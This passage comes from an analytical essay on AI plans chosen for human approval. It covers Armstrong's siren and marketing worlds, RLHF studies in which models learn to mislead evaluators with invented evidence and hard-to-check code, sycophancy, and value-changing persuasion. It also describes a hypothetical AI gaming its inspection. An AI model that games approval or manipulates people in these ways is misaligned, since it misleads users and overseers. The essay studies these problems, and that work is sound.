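The last column of the table drops that assumption. One plan in 10,000 now contains a trick that makes it far more appealing than any ordinary plan. Plans with tricks are no better or worse on average than other plans, and the tricks differ so much in strength that the plan with the strongest one wins regardless of its quality. A search of 1,000 plans usually contains no tricks and works well. A search of 10,000 contains at least one about 63% of the time, and a search of 100,000 almost always does. When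 a search includes a trick, the AI proposes a plan that is no better, on average, than one picked at random. In statistical terms, the plans' power to impress now has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than a bell curve allows.

Even with tricks, the expected quality of the chosen plan falls only to 0, the same as a random pick. The search does worse than that only if there is a trade-off between seeming good and being good. If the tricks use up money and effort, so that plans containing them have an average quality of −3, a search of 100,000 plans will choose one with a quality of about −3.

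### Does seeming good cost anything?

So Armstrong's more alarming conclusion, that the winning future may well be terrible, depends on a trade-off that several commenters doubted existed. One pointed out that the future people find most attractive may not be the best, but that this is no reason to expect it to be worse than a typical attractive one. If apparent appeal is people's best estimate of quality, the most appealing option is still their best bet. The two columns without tricks support this commenter's argument.

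Armstrong replied that resources are limited. If people want both apples and bananas but ask only for bananas, the world with the most bananas will probably contain no apples, because everything that could have been used to grow apples has been used to grow bananas.

Another commenter argued that the things people value tend to come together. A society with few abortions will probably also have few unwanted pregnancies and less poverty, and an engineer who designs a car for speed and efficiency will end up with an aerodynamic one without aiming for it. Armstrong pointed out that a world with no abortions might be one with no conceptions, or no people. The commenter answered that we could simply describe more carefully what we want. But Armstrong's marketing world is optimised only to get people to choose it, not to satisfy a list of good things, so it would lose real liberty wherever that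 made it look freer.

The commenter seems right about ordinary cases. Education and wealth do tend to improve together, and a search limited to familiar kinds of societies can rely on that. It's much less clear that such connections would hold in a world whose inhabitants are puppets, where a superintelligence can produce the appearance of prosperity without its usual causes.

A marketing world needn't be dreadful either. One commenter imagined people who know that their society will exist only if an inspector likes the look of it. They cover it with flashing lights and live as they please underneath. They would be better off without the lights, but their lives aren't terrible. Similarly, a search for the plan the nurse will most readily approve is likely to leave her paying too much rent for a sea view. To conclude that she would lose everything she has, we need further assumptions about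 what must be sacrificed to make a plan as appealing as possible.

### Searching less

Armstrong's remedies all involve searching less hard. The simplest is to accept any future that people would judge "pretty cool" or really great, and to choose among those at random. That group would include siren and marketing worlds, but ordinary good worlds would far outnumber them. A commenter called Lumifer suggested going through futures one at a time and stopping at the first acceptable one, which Armstrong thought better than his own version of a limited search.

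In the model with tricks, suppose the nurse will take any plan whose appeal is at least two standard deviations above average, and the AI picks one of those at random. The expected quality is about 1.7, compared with 2.1 for the best of 1,000. But only about one in 230 acceptable plans contains a trick, and that proportion stays the same however many plans the AI considers, so the expected quality never falls to 0.

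Setting the bar too high lowers the expected quality in this model. If the nurse insists on an appeal four standard deviations above average, about three in four of the plans that qualify contain tricks, because hardly any ordinary plan is that appealing. As one commenter noted, it is counter-intuitive that a stricter standard could make a horrific result more likely.

People could also limit the number of futures they consider. In a comment, Armstrong supposes that one possible world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A random search of 10^102 worlds would then find about a hundred acceptable ones and almost certainly no dangerous ones. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody knows the real proportions.

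His most practical suggestion is to look only at futures that could follow from real choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions, such as which charities to support or which stocks to buy, give 2^25 combinations, a little over 33 million. He thinks a set this small probably won't include a marketing world. He also expects at least one combination to be good, because people believe the decisions are important. But the remedy works only if tricks are very rare. If they were as common as one in 10,000, 33 million futures would contain more than 3,000 of them.

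Futures that people find acceptable may not be good ones. A commenter noted that a world run by an AI whose designers had got its values slightly wrong could look just like a siren or marketing world. Such near misses are probably more common than successes, in which case picking at random among acceptable futures would often pick one. Another commenter imagined that one of the twenty-five decisions is whether to buy shares in a small AI company, which will later build an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. To help its own future pass inspection, that AI could put up billboards with a persuasive argument for building it, which the inspectors would read in the simulation. The example illustrates why Armstrong had called it "absolutely crucial" that none of the AIs in these futures be trying to win approval.

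Christiano, whose work had partly inspired the post, saw no clear reason to make the search more powerful than the process that evaluates its results. His own proposal had used brute-force search only to find formal descriptions of physics and human brains, not to look for good worlds. Armstrong replied that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, while an excellent evaluation would require solving most of the problem of giving an AI the right values. The imbalance is hard to avoid in the nurse's case, because the AI searches and she evaluates what it finds.

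A later commenter asked whether the real lesson was to model our uncertainty carefully rather than to avoid optimising. Armstrong largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful. In the model, an AI that knew about the tricks could discard every plan with impossibly high appeal and then search the rest as widely as it liked, but this works only for tricks that someone has thought of.

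One commenter proposed a way to measure how serious the problem is. People would tell the AI only half of what they want, let it optimise for that half, and count how often they also got the other half. Nobody can do this with whole futures, but researchers have done something similar with language models by training a model to win human approval and then checking whether its answers have also become more correct.

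### Training language models for approval

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, the reward model, learns to predict people's ratings. Its predictions then replace people's own ratings during training. The training favours whatever people approve of, so it has a similar effect to searching through finished options for the one people will most readily accept.

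Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training models on human feedback makes them more convincing without making them more correct. They used two small models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs to solve set problems. For the questions, the team tried two reward models, one based on users' general preferences between chatbots and the other on human judgments of similar answers and arguments. For the programs, they rewarded any output that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

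They then had people judge 250 outputs from each model before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right and could consult the passage. Ten computing or electronics students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
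|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With general preferences it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result. Approval also became weaker evidence that an output was correct. If people accepted wrong outputs as often as in the first row of the table, the likelihood ratio of approval could be at most 2.1 before training and 1.4 afterwards. Approval could then raise a 50% probability that an output was correct to at most 68% before training and 59% afterwards.

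Wen and colleagues examined how the trained models persuaded people. The question-answering model had invented evidence before training, but afterwards its inventions were more believable and it no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read. One of them passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% and had an error that was easy to find. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazy. A model trained directly on correctness instead improved at the task, and its mistakes misled people far less often.

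This looks like a small-scale marketing world, but the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages to a small fraction of their length during training. They estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages. The model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so the model could learn little except how to sound right.

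Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both the trained model and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They retrained in only this one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The code for the programming setting had a milder form of the same fault, which cut short about a third of the problems. But the LessWrong version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, says they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there. In a reply in the same post, Wen's team said that many companies shorten texts in training, and that the team had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real people don't have time to check long documents.

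The critique shows that the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people, but the experiment is still relevant to the nurse's case. With the full passages, correct answers were possible and the reward model could detect them, so training for approval improved the answers. When the full passages were missing, the same kind of training rewarded little except persuasiveness. The nurse has no passage against which to check claims about the next ten years, so her situation is closer to the faulty set-up than to the corrected one.

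Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and note that this has happened in products that developers tuned on user feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how flattering models affect beginners, quotes OpenAI's explanation that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

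Other work suggests that this incident was an extreme case of a common tendency. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises Sharma and colleagues' analysis of preference data that the AI company Anthropic has used. People were more likely to prefer a response if it matched what the user already believed, and optimising for their preferences sometimes made models less truthful. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes tests by Fanous and colleagues in which models gave way to the user in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions. In 14.7% of cases, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed.

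More recent models have the same tendency. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on how chatbots write, reports a comparison in which eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. It also describes how Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on important tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they agreed with false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Warmth is one of the things people approve of, though it isn't the same as approval.

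Developers can also train for persuasiveness directly. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a project in which researchers searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs by the same author with similar content and dates but very different numbers of likes. Their model learned from the differences and became more persuasive than models like GPT-4. Since the two tweets in a pair made much the same claim, the extra likes presumably had more to do with the wording than with the quality of the product.

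Flattery differs from the persuasion in Armstrong's argument because the model moves towards the user's opinion instead of moving the user towards its own. But a search for agreement would still reward flattery, since the easiest plan to get the nurse to accept is often one she already half wants, and the AI only has to find out which one that is. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) notes that when models encourage risky actions, this tends to score well in short-term evaluations. The nurse's agreement is a short-term measure too, because she gives it after an hour and the plan lasts ten years. If she had started out half wanting to stay in her job, the same search would probably have recommended staying. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in moral disputes,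 where models supported either side depending on whose version of the story they were given.

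## What if persuasion changes what the person wants?

So far, the nurse's adviser has worked with the values she already had. Suppose it changes them instead. It tells her nothing false and hides nothing relevant, but over weeks of conversation she comes to care less about living near her sister and looking after patients, and more about solitude and making things by hand. She takes up boatbuilding, and at 51 she says it was the best decision of her life, which is true by the values she now has.

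The calculations with Bayes' rule assumed that a plan was good or bad for her before the AI said anything, so her agreement could be evidence either way. That assumption fails if the conversation helps to determine what is good for her. If an AI could make her love whatever she agreed to, she would later say that its advice had always been good, and she would say the same if it had talked her into tax law instead.

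Armstrong distinguishes three things people mean by an AI "hacking" a human. The AI may get her to do a particular thing, by argument, trickery or force. It may change her values so that she prefers certain outcomes. Or it may overwhelm her independence so completely that she becomes a weak extension of the AI. He noted that different systems are vulnerable to different kinds of hacking. The four forms of the persuasion criterion also differ in which kinds they are vulnerable to.

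An AI that can get a person to take a single action can undermine both actual agreement, which depends on one yes, and human approval as a training signal, which depends on ratings. The person can say yes or give a good rating without any change in what she cares about. She may regret it the next morning, so requiring her to still agree a month later would catch many of these cases.

A waiting period doesn't protect against a change of values, because the nurse will still agree in a month. The two forms that rely on A(o), her probability of accepting an option, also fail. A(o) counts her acceptance even if the conversation changed her values, so an agreement search will favour any option that comes with an effective way of changing them. Under hypothetical agreement, the AI predicts that she would come to love boatbuilding if it talked to her for long enough. The plan then goes ahead without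 that conversation, so she has to live with it while still wanting to be near her sister.

If the AI overwhelms her independence, all four forms fail, and so does any safeguard that relies on her asking questions or changing her mind. Her agreement then doesn't count even as consent, because it is in effect the AI's decision.

### The pill and the long talk

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* argues against trusting agreement that comes after a change of values. Its example is someone considering a pill that would make him think it right to murder 12-year-olds in secret. He would be wrong to conclude that it's a great pill to take because the murders would be all right once he had taken it.

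The article compares this to a pill that changes how many apples someone thinks are on a table without changing how many there are. On this theory, when a person calls something "right", he refers to what his mind, as it is now, would settle on after ideal reflection. Imagining himself with a different mind doesn't change what he is referring to. The man who has taken the pill "now wants to do something other than what is right", so his agreement that murder is right doesn't show that it is.

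The example is persuasive partly because of the victims, since the murders would be wrong whatever the man wanted. The nurse's plan mostly concerns her own life, where her tastes do seem to matter. If a harmless pill made her enjoy olives, olives would become a good thing for her to eat, and she might sensibly take the pill for that reason. A defender of the criterion could say that boatbuilding is more like olives than like murder. That seems right about the pleasure of working with wood, but not about her sister, whom she values for more than enjoyment. The nurse now sees ceasing to care about her sister as a loss, even if she would never feel it.

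A further difficulty is that the theory determines what is right for each person at a single moment. After the pill, the man has a new mind and uses "right" to refer to something else. The argument therefore implies that someone deciding whether to take the pill should ignore his later agreement, but it doesn't show that the nurse's values at 41 still have authority over her when an AI first meets her at 51.

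People also change their values because of what others tell them, and they are often glad of it. In one of Arbital's examples, a person wants revenge on the Capulet family until someone talks with him at length about how revenge affects civilisations. In another, a person wants to outlaw green shoes and believes he does so out of goodness, until he sees how bitter he feels towards the people who wear them. If persuasion were just a slower version of a pill that changes values, we would have to say that these people had been corrupted too.

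The man who took the pill is glad too, so gladness can't distinguish the two cases. They differ because the talk about revenge worked through facts about revenge. If feuds did societies good, an honest talk would not have changed what the man who heard it wanted, whereas the pill works whatever is true of murder. But a conversation can also work regardless of the facts. If the same adviser could just as easily have talked him into a feud, his change of heart is no evidence about feuds. Arbital's theory therefore counts valid arguments and excludes those that "merely change our minds", though someone still has to judge which arguments are valid.

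### Which self should decide?

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew struggled for more than a decade over whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected parenthood to change what he valued. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he asks which values a person should use in such a decision. The same question arises for an AI that gives advice.

One answer is to let the person's later self decide. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed such a test for "nudges", which are changes in how a government presents a choice that leave all the options open. Under their test, a nudge is legitimate if the person, fully informed and thinking clearly, would be glad of it afterwards. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), Pettigrew imagines that he prefers to stay childless and the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child, his preferences reverse and he is glad of the nudge.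 The nudge passes the test, even though the government pushed him into a life he didn't want on the grounds that he would come to want it.

In his starker example, Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. The risk disappears if she waits three months. But if she doesn't wait, she will love her child and wouldn't exchange it for any other. She will then be glad she didn't wait, but that is a bad reason to conceive now.

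The later self's judgment may also fail to settle the choice. Paul and Sunstein (2025) acknowledge in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test is indeterminate for some life-changing choices, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. Pettigrew's character Cheragh would be unhappy either way. If she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise until the book no longer meets them, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

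In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues worked out what AI systems would do if they aimed to satisfy one or another of these selves. In their model, a person scores each of the AI's actions according to his state of mind, which those actions can change. Bob gives −100 the first time an AI shows him conspiracy theories. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, who gives +100 for each further showing. His total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and +100 after three, so an AI that maximises the sum of the scores he gives at the time will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

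If only Bob's final opinion counts, the AI will convert him even when it plans only one step ahead. The persuasion criterion is close to this rule, since it relies on what the nurse says at the end of the conversation. Carroll and colleagues see a similar rule in the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, where people judge a response after reading it.

They also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases. If a changed person would on average be more satisfied than the unchanged person could ever be, a system that maximises satisfaction from moment to moment will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. For example, ten years of contented boatbuilding would far outweigh a few weeks of unwelcome persuasion.

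Giving authority to the earlier self also causes problems. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when developers recorded his preferences, the AI would keep him one and convert him back if he recovered. Charlie endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought, so a therapy chatbot would encourage them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would come to dislike the life. An AI that served this ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even when he was miserable.

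Requiring a person's earlier and later selves to agree can permit too little or too much. Carroll and colleagues consider a strict version, in which the AI may act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, this permits no action. A looser version requires only that the person prefer the choice both before and after. Pettigrew shows that this permits too much by imagining a second parent, who prefers parenthood at both times but comes to value his whole life far less.

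| Case | Whose values | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | Before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| | Weighted average | 12 | 38 |
| Unhappy parent | Before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| | After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| | Weighted average | 120 | 99 |

The averages are Pettigrew's own solution. He treats a person as a group of selves and gives each a weight, here three quarters for the earlier self and one quarter for the later one. The childless life keeps its original value because the person's wants change only if they adopt. Staying childless rightly has the higher average for the unhappy parent, but adopting has the higher average for the happy parent, so Pettigrew ends up approving the same nudge that made Thaler and Sunstein's test look wrong.

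The method does worse against a persuader who can choose how happy the later self will be. In the happy parent's case, the method favours parenthood if the later self values it at more than 24. Cutting the later self's weight to one twentieth raises that threshold only to 88, which is still below a value of 128. Pettigrew says that a person owes no weight to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent. That deals with the murder pill, but the nurse wouldn't find a love of boats abhorrent. She may also give little weight to a self she doesn't recognise. But many people have never decided how much their future selves should count, and an AI that can change the nurse's values can presumably influence that decision too.

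Another option is to judge by neither self's values. Designers could pick one set of values as correct, but they would have to justify the choice. They could use the values she would have developed without the AI, but then the AI could never help her improve on them. A comment in *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* adds that these values will become harder to work out as people's lives become more entangled with AI.

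Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules and found that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. They assumed perfect knowledge of what the person would prefer in every state of mind, so learning more about people would not remove the problem. They also note that the same points can describe a good change. For example, a child may hate piano practice at first and later love it, and most parents would approve. The objection to Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories must therefore rest on something the points don't capture, such as how the AI brought it about or what he now believes.

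### Corruption by an AI that means well

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, has argued that an AI sincerely trying to help could corrupt people's values by accident. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, and a deliberate search can find inputs that make them fail badly. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. An AI might give people new powers faster than their moral development could keep up, or offer them pleasures more addictive than any video game.

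Trying to find out what the nurse most wants can also do harm, because the search may pick out errors in her values, much as a search for her agreement may pick out tricks. If she asks the AI for the best arguments about what she owes her sister, it may find one that is wrong but extremely persuasive and pass it on in good faith.

A commenter asked how a person's values could be mistaken, since those values are the standard. Dai said he had no formal answer, but he thought values probably make sense only in a small range of situations, and that it would be wrong to treat their random behaviour elsewhere as what the person really wants. This is plausible for choices far outside human experience. It is less convincing for the nurse's choice, because people have moved abroad and changed trades for centuries.

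Another commenter expected careful reasoning to catch many such errors, since people can often tell when they are out of their depth. Dai agreed that reasoning and gut feeling can check each other, but he thought both could be wrong in the same direction and would probably fail under strong enough pressure. Someone else trusted gut feeling more, and argued that if a grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people, the feeling that this is wrong is a safety check on reflection.

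Dai argued that an AI with good values could still corrupt someone while trying hard not to, because it may often be unsure what to do and unable to ask her without influencing her answer. If it is cautious enough to avoid this, it will do little for her. It also has no agreed definition of corruption to rely on, since a change that is corruption under one ethical system is an improvement under another, as the comment in *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* observes. For example, the nurse's sister and her boatbuilding teacher would probably describe her new values very differently.

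### Asking beforehand

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thought people could protect themselves by giving or refusing consent in advance. He was discussing a scenario where an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. A commenter said that a clever enough AI wouldn't need violence, because it could get people to want the drip. Loosemore called this guesswork about what an AI could do. He also argued that people asked beforehand would refuse to let an AI engineer them into accepting things they would otherwise reject, and that designers could build in a check that stops it from going ahead without permission.

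This gives authority to the earlier self but still allows changes that the earlier self wants. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness in everything and wishes he cared a little more for frivolity. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail will change him, and he can agree to that in advance. The nurse would presumably refuse if an AI asked to make her care less about her sister.

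But her answer depends on how the AI words the question. She would almost certainly let it describe a plan and answer her objections, and that could be the same conversation. If the AI chooses the wording, it can persuade her to give permission just as it can persuade her to accept the plan.

Even an honest AI may be unable to tell the nurse what she is agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she couldn't have learned without it, and personally transformative if it substantially changes her point of view, including her core preferences (quoted in Friedman 2015, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*). Acquiring new values through persuasion could be both. The AI can warn the nurse that she will care less about her sister, but she has to hear the arguments to understand why this might come to seem reasonable,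 and by then they may have persuaded her.

A patient who has never had an operation can still give informed consent, partly because she can ask people who have had it how it went. But if the nurse asked people who had been through the same persuasion, they would all judge it by the values it gave them.

There may also be no obvious moment to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love as changing people little by little, although smiling at a new acquaintance or having coffee together changes nobody's life. One of Loosemore's critics similarly argued that people would agree to slightly tastier food, then to something slightly more pleasurable still, and could consent to every step toward a state they would have refused at the start.

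The nurse could instead consent to limits on the process. Before the first conversation, she could write down what she cares about most and have the AI stop if her answers later moved too far from the list. She wouldn't have to foresee any argument. If she stopped caring about her sister, the AI would have to end the conversations, even if she wanted to continue. But the limits would protect whatever a person wrote down. The man who wanted revenge on the Capulets would have listed revenge, so the limits would have protected that desire too.

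## Can we count only fair persuasion?

Limits on how far a person's values may move would block good changes along with bad ones. A more selective fix is to count a person's agreement only if the AI won it with good arguments. The nurse's yes would count if it came from facts and sound reasoning, but not if it came from flattery or six hours of talk in the middle of the night.

Extrapolated volition, or what a better-informed version of a person would want, is defined to exclude unfair persuasion. In Arbital's definition, the arguments that this version considers count only if they aren't "hacking my brain".

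In the simplest example of the theory, someone asks a friend for orange juice. The friend finds only lemonade in the refrigerator and brings that, because the person would have asked for it if he had known what was there. This example doesn't need a condition that persuasion be fair, because learning what is in a refrigerator can't do much damage to anyone's mind. The condition matters when the imagined, better-informed person hears arguments about what to value. If a superintelligence listed everything that would change someone's mind, the list might include a pattern of rotating pixel spirals that disrupts the human brain. Seeing it would change the person's mind, so a theory that counted every change of mind would have to count that one.

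Arbital doesn't say what conditions separate valid arguments from those that merely change our minds, except that they must be conditions we would endorse.

Under the theory, a valid argument can also fail to persuade anyone. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would keep making them no matter what anyone told it about murder, without making an error of reasoning. Arbital concludes that a moral argument can be valid even if some minds would never accept it. So the nurse's adviser might have an excellent argument for staying that doesn't persuade her.

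### Ideal advisers and their critics

Philosophers had been working on a similar idea for decades. Henry Sidgwick suggested it, and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed it into what Rosati (1995) calls "Ideal Advisor" accounts of a person's good. In Brandt's version (1979), what is good for someone depends on what she would desire if she were fully informed. Railton asked instead what her fully informed self would want her actual self to want. The difference matters because a fully informed nurse would not want to take a course in boatbuilding, since she would already know everything it teaches, but she might still want her actual self to take it. Loeb (1995) says such theories appeal to us partly because the motives we would have with full information seem better than those we have when we are mistaken or only partly informed.

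Connie Rosati objects that a person may not care what her ideal adviser wants for her. In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must feel empathy to grasp how much this hurts them, so it might recommend tact. But if she has no empathy, she may not care about the advice. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself who loves chocolate wants her to.

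Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. She argues that only a sensitive person can fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and only an insensitive person can fully appreciate a life of stubborn insensitivity. An adviser who could appreciate both would have no character of its own with which to prefer either. Norlin replies that she shows only that such a being is hard to imagine. He adds that her objections apply to advisers who know everything, and that she might accept one who knows as much as the person being advised is capable of knowing.

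David Sobel asked in 1994 how the adviser would find out what each possible life is like. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of his argument by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes two ways the adviser could live these lives in turn. If it remembers each one, by the second it knows too much to live as the actual person would. If it forgets each life before starting the next, its judgments at different times may conflict, and something has to decide between them. According to Murphy (1999), Sobel thinks that the limits these theories remove from people are fundamental in shaping their capacity to value things. Gwern answers that Sobel demands an adviser who never errs, but that someone following any moral theory may err, so we can let the adviser contradict itself occasionally.

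Arguments raise the same difficulty as lives, because what a person has already heard affects how she hears what comes next. If the adviser begins with how short life is, the nurse's attachment to her sister may sound like timidity. If it begins with her sister, the point about life being short may sound like an excuse. Ten arguments can come in about 3.6 million different orders. Suppose only one order in a thousand would lead her to accept a bad plan, which could happen even if all ten arguments were valid. An adviser that picked an order at random would mislead her one time in a thousand, but one that chose the order to win her agreement would have more than 3,600 misleading orders to pick from. Gwern's tolerance of occasional errors seems right if the errors are accidental, but a persuader can search for the orders that produce them.

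Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which applies the theory to all of humanity, discusses a small version of this problem. It imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helpful AI could work out what he would want if he learned that his preferences are circular. If his answer would vary wildly with the explanation he got, the page recommends a simpler approach, such as letting him pick his own toppings. That is sensible for pizza, but for the nurse it would mean going back to what she wants without any persuasion.

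Enoch's objection bears most directly on the persuasion criterion. In a 2005 passage that a reader quotes in the comments on Gwern's summary, he asks why we keep a watch's batteries charged. We do it because the watch is meant to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and we would have no reason to care about the batteries.

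A defender of fair persuasion faces the same choice. If the nurse's agreement indicates whether a plan is good for her, it makes sense to insist on good arguments, but the defender needs a reason to believe those arguments lead to good plans. If her agreement is what makes the plan good, it is unclear why agreement won by spirals should be any worse.

One reply compares value with colour. On the account that Norlin calls standard, a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions, and there is nothing more to being yellow than that. Still, nobody would choose a car's paint under a red lamp, so we can have reasons to insist on good conditions even where people's responses settle the matter. However, people largely agree about what counts as good light but not about what counts as a good conversation in which to reconsider one's life. Sobel also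 replied to Enoch, who answered him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

### An adviser who never lies

To count only fair persuasion, someone has to decide which persuasion is unfair. A blatant lie is an easy case, so a better test is an adviser who says only true things but chooses which ones to say. Suppose the nurse's adviser tells her that most graduates of the boatbuilding school find jobs, that flats like hers are selling quickly, and that she once wrote that she had never been happier than on the water. It doesn't tell her that half of those graduates leave the trade within five years, or remind her that she called her patients the best part of her week.

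Many writers would judge the adviser by how it persuades. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat manipulation as covert influence that exploits a person's weaknesses. The adviser's influence is covert in one respect, because the nurse doesn't know what it has left out. But she knows that it is recommending the plan, and it could tell her that it has mentioned only the points in favour. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, thinks manipulation needn't be covert, because advertisements can manipulate people who know what advertisements are for.

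It is also unclear which weakness the adviser exploits. The nurse reasons well from the facts she has, and failing to guess the others is hardly a flaw in her reasoning. Calling every selection of facts unfair would make honest advice unfair too, because nobody can cover everything relevant to ten years of a life in an hour. To tell a fair selection from an unfair one, we need to know something besides the method, such as what the selection leads her to choose.

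Tarsney's own test depends only on a statement's effect. An AI's statement is manipulative if it tends to lead a person to choose an option that she would judge, in what he calls semi-ideal conditions, to be worse than the one she would otherwise have chosen. In those conditions, she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to the choice and has had enough time to think about it, but he doesn't assume that she thinks well. Researchers can put real people in roughly these conditions and ask for their judgments, without deciding what is rational or valuable. They also don't have to establish what an AI believes or intends, which is hard and may not even make sense for present systems.

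He designed the test to catch true statements that mislead. In one of his examples, a news channel reports an endless series of crimes by members of one group, which implies that the group is unusually criminal without saying so. In another, a car maker advertises a safety award but omits that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation.

By this test, the adviser has manipulated the nurse if she would have preferred to stay after seeing the figures on graduates and everything else, but not if she would still have wanted to go. (Her letters aren't public, so the definition has to be stretched slightly to include them.) The verdict is clear, but her actual agreement adds no evidence. We can't tell whether it counts until we know what she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions, and once we know that, we already know whether to recommend the plan.

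This is less of a problem for Tarsney, who wants a standard for judging AI systems and isn't defending the persuasion criterion. Researchers could compare what a sample of people chose after talking to a model with what they endorsed when they had fuller information. If the two usually matched, the nurse would have some reason to trust the model. But Tarsney estimates that assessing even one model would take thousands of hours of human work, and companies can easily adjust a model after it has been assessed.

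In comments under *Hacking humans*, Armstrong suggested judging persuasion by how well it works. He observed that people accept a quiet chat and condemn brainwashing partly because brainwashing works so much better. Dagon asked whether he was sure that only efficacy was involved, and suspected him of trying to protect something like free will without defining it. Dagon thought it would be better to work out the underlying goals and write them into the AI's objectives. Armstrong wasn't sure, but he was confident that efficacy played a part. He gave the stereotype of conservative parents who panic when their children go to university. He thought such parents are troubled less by what the lecturers teach, or how they teach it, than by the expectation that their children will change their beliefs.

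Few people would call a university education unfair just because it succeeds in changing students' minds. Armstrong's formal condition, that an AI can convince anyone of anything, gives a sharper test of fairness, which is whether the persuader could have used the same means to win agreement to the opposite view. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar criterion in the essay *On the limits of idealized values*. It counts against a process of persuasion if it would have worked whatever its content.

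The nurse's adviser fails this test, even if it picked the plan it thought best for her, because it could have persuaded her to stay by choosing other true facts. The test is right for deciding whether to treat her agreement as evidence, but it is too strict as a test of fairness. Carlsmith points out that people grow attached to the town and family they were born into, and that most would have grown attached to a different town or family in the same way.

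The efficacy test can also miss unfair persuasion. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. The novel passes the test because nobody could put a different message into it and get the same effect. The altruist now sees that effect as brainwashing, although after reading the novel he would think it had shown him a more compelling way to live.

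The tests also disagree when we change the case slightly:

| Case | By method | By result | By efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected truths lead the nurse to a plan she would reject on fuller information | Unclear | Unfair | Unfair |
| Selected truths lead her to a plan she would still choose | Unclear | Fair | Unfair |
| A pattern of spirals leads her to a plan she would still choose | Unfair | Fair | Unfair, if other patterns could sell her other plans |
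| A novel turns an altruist into an egoist | Fair | Unclear | Fair |

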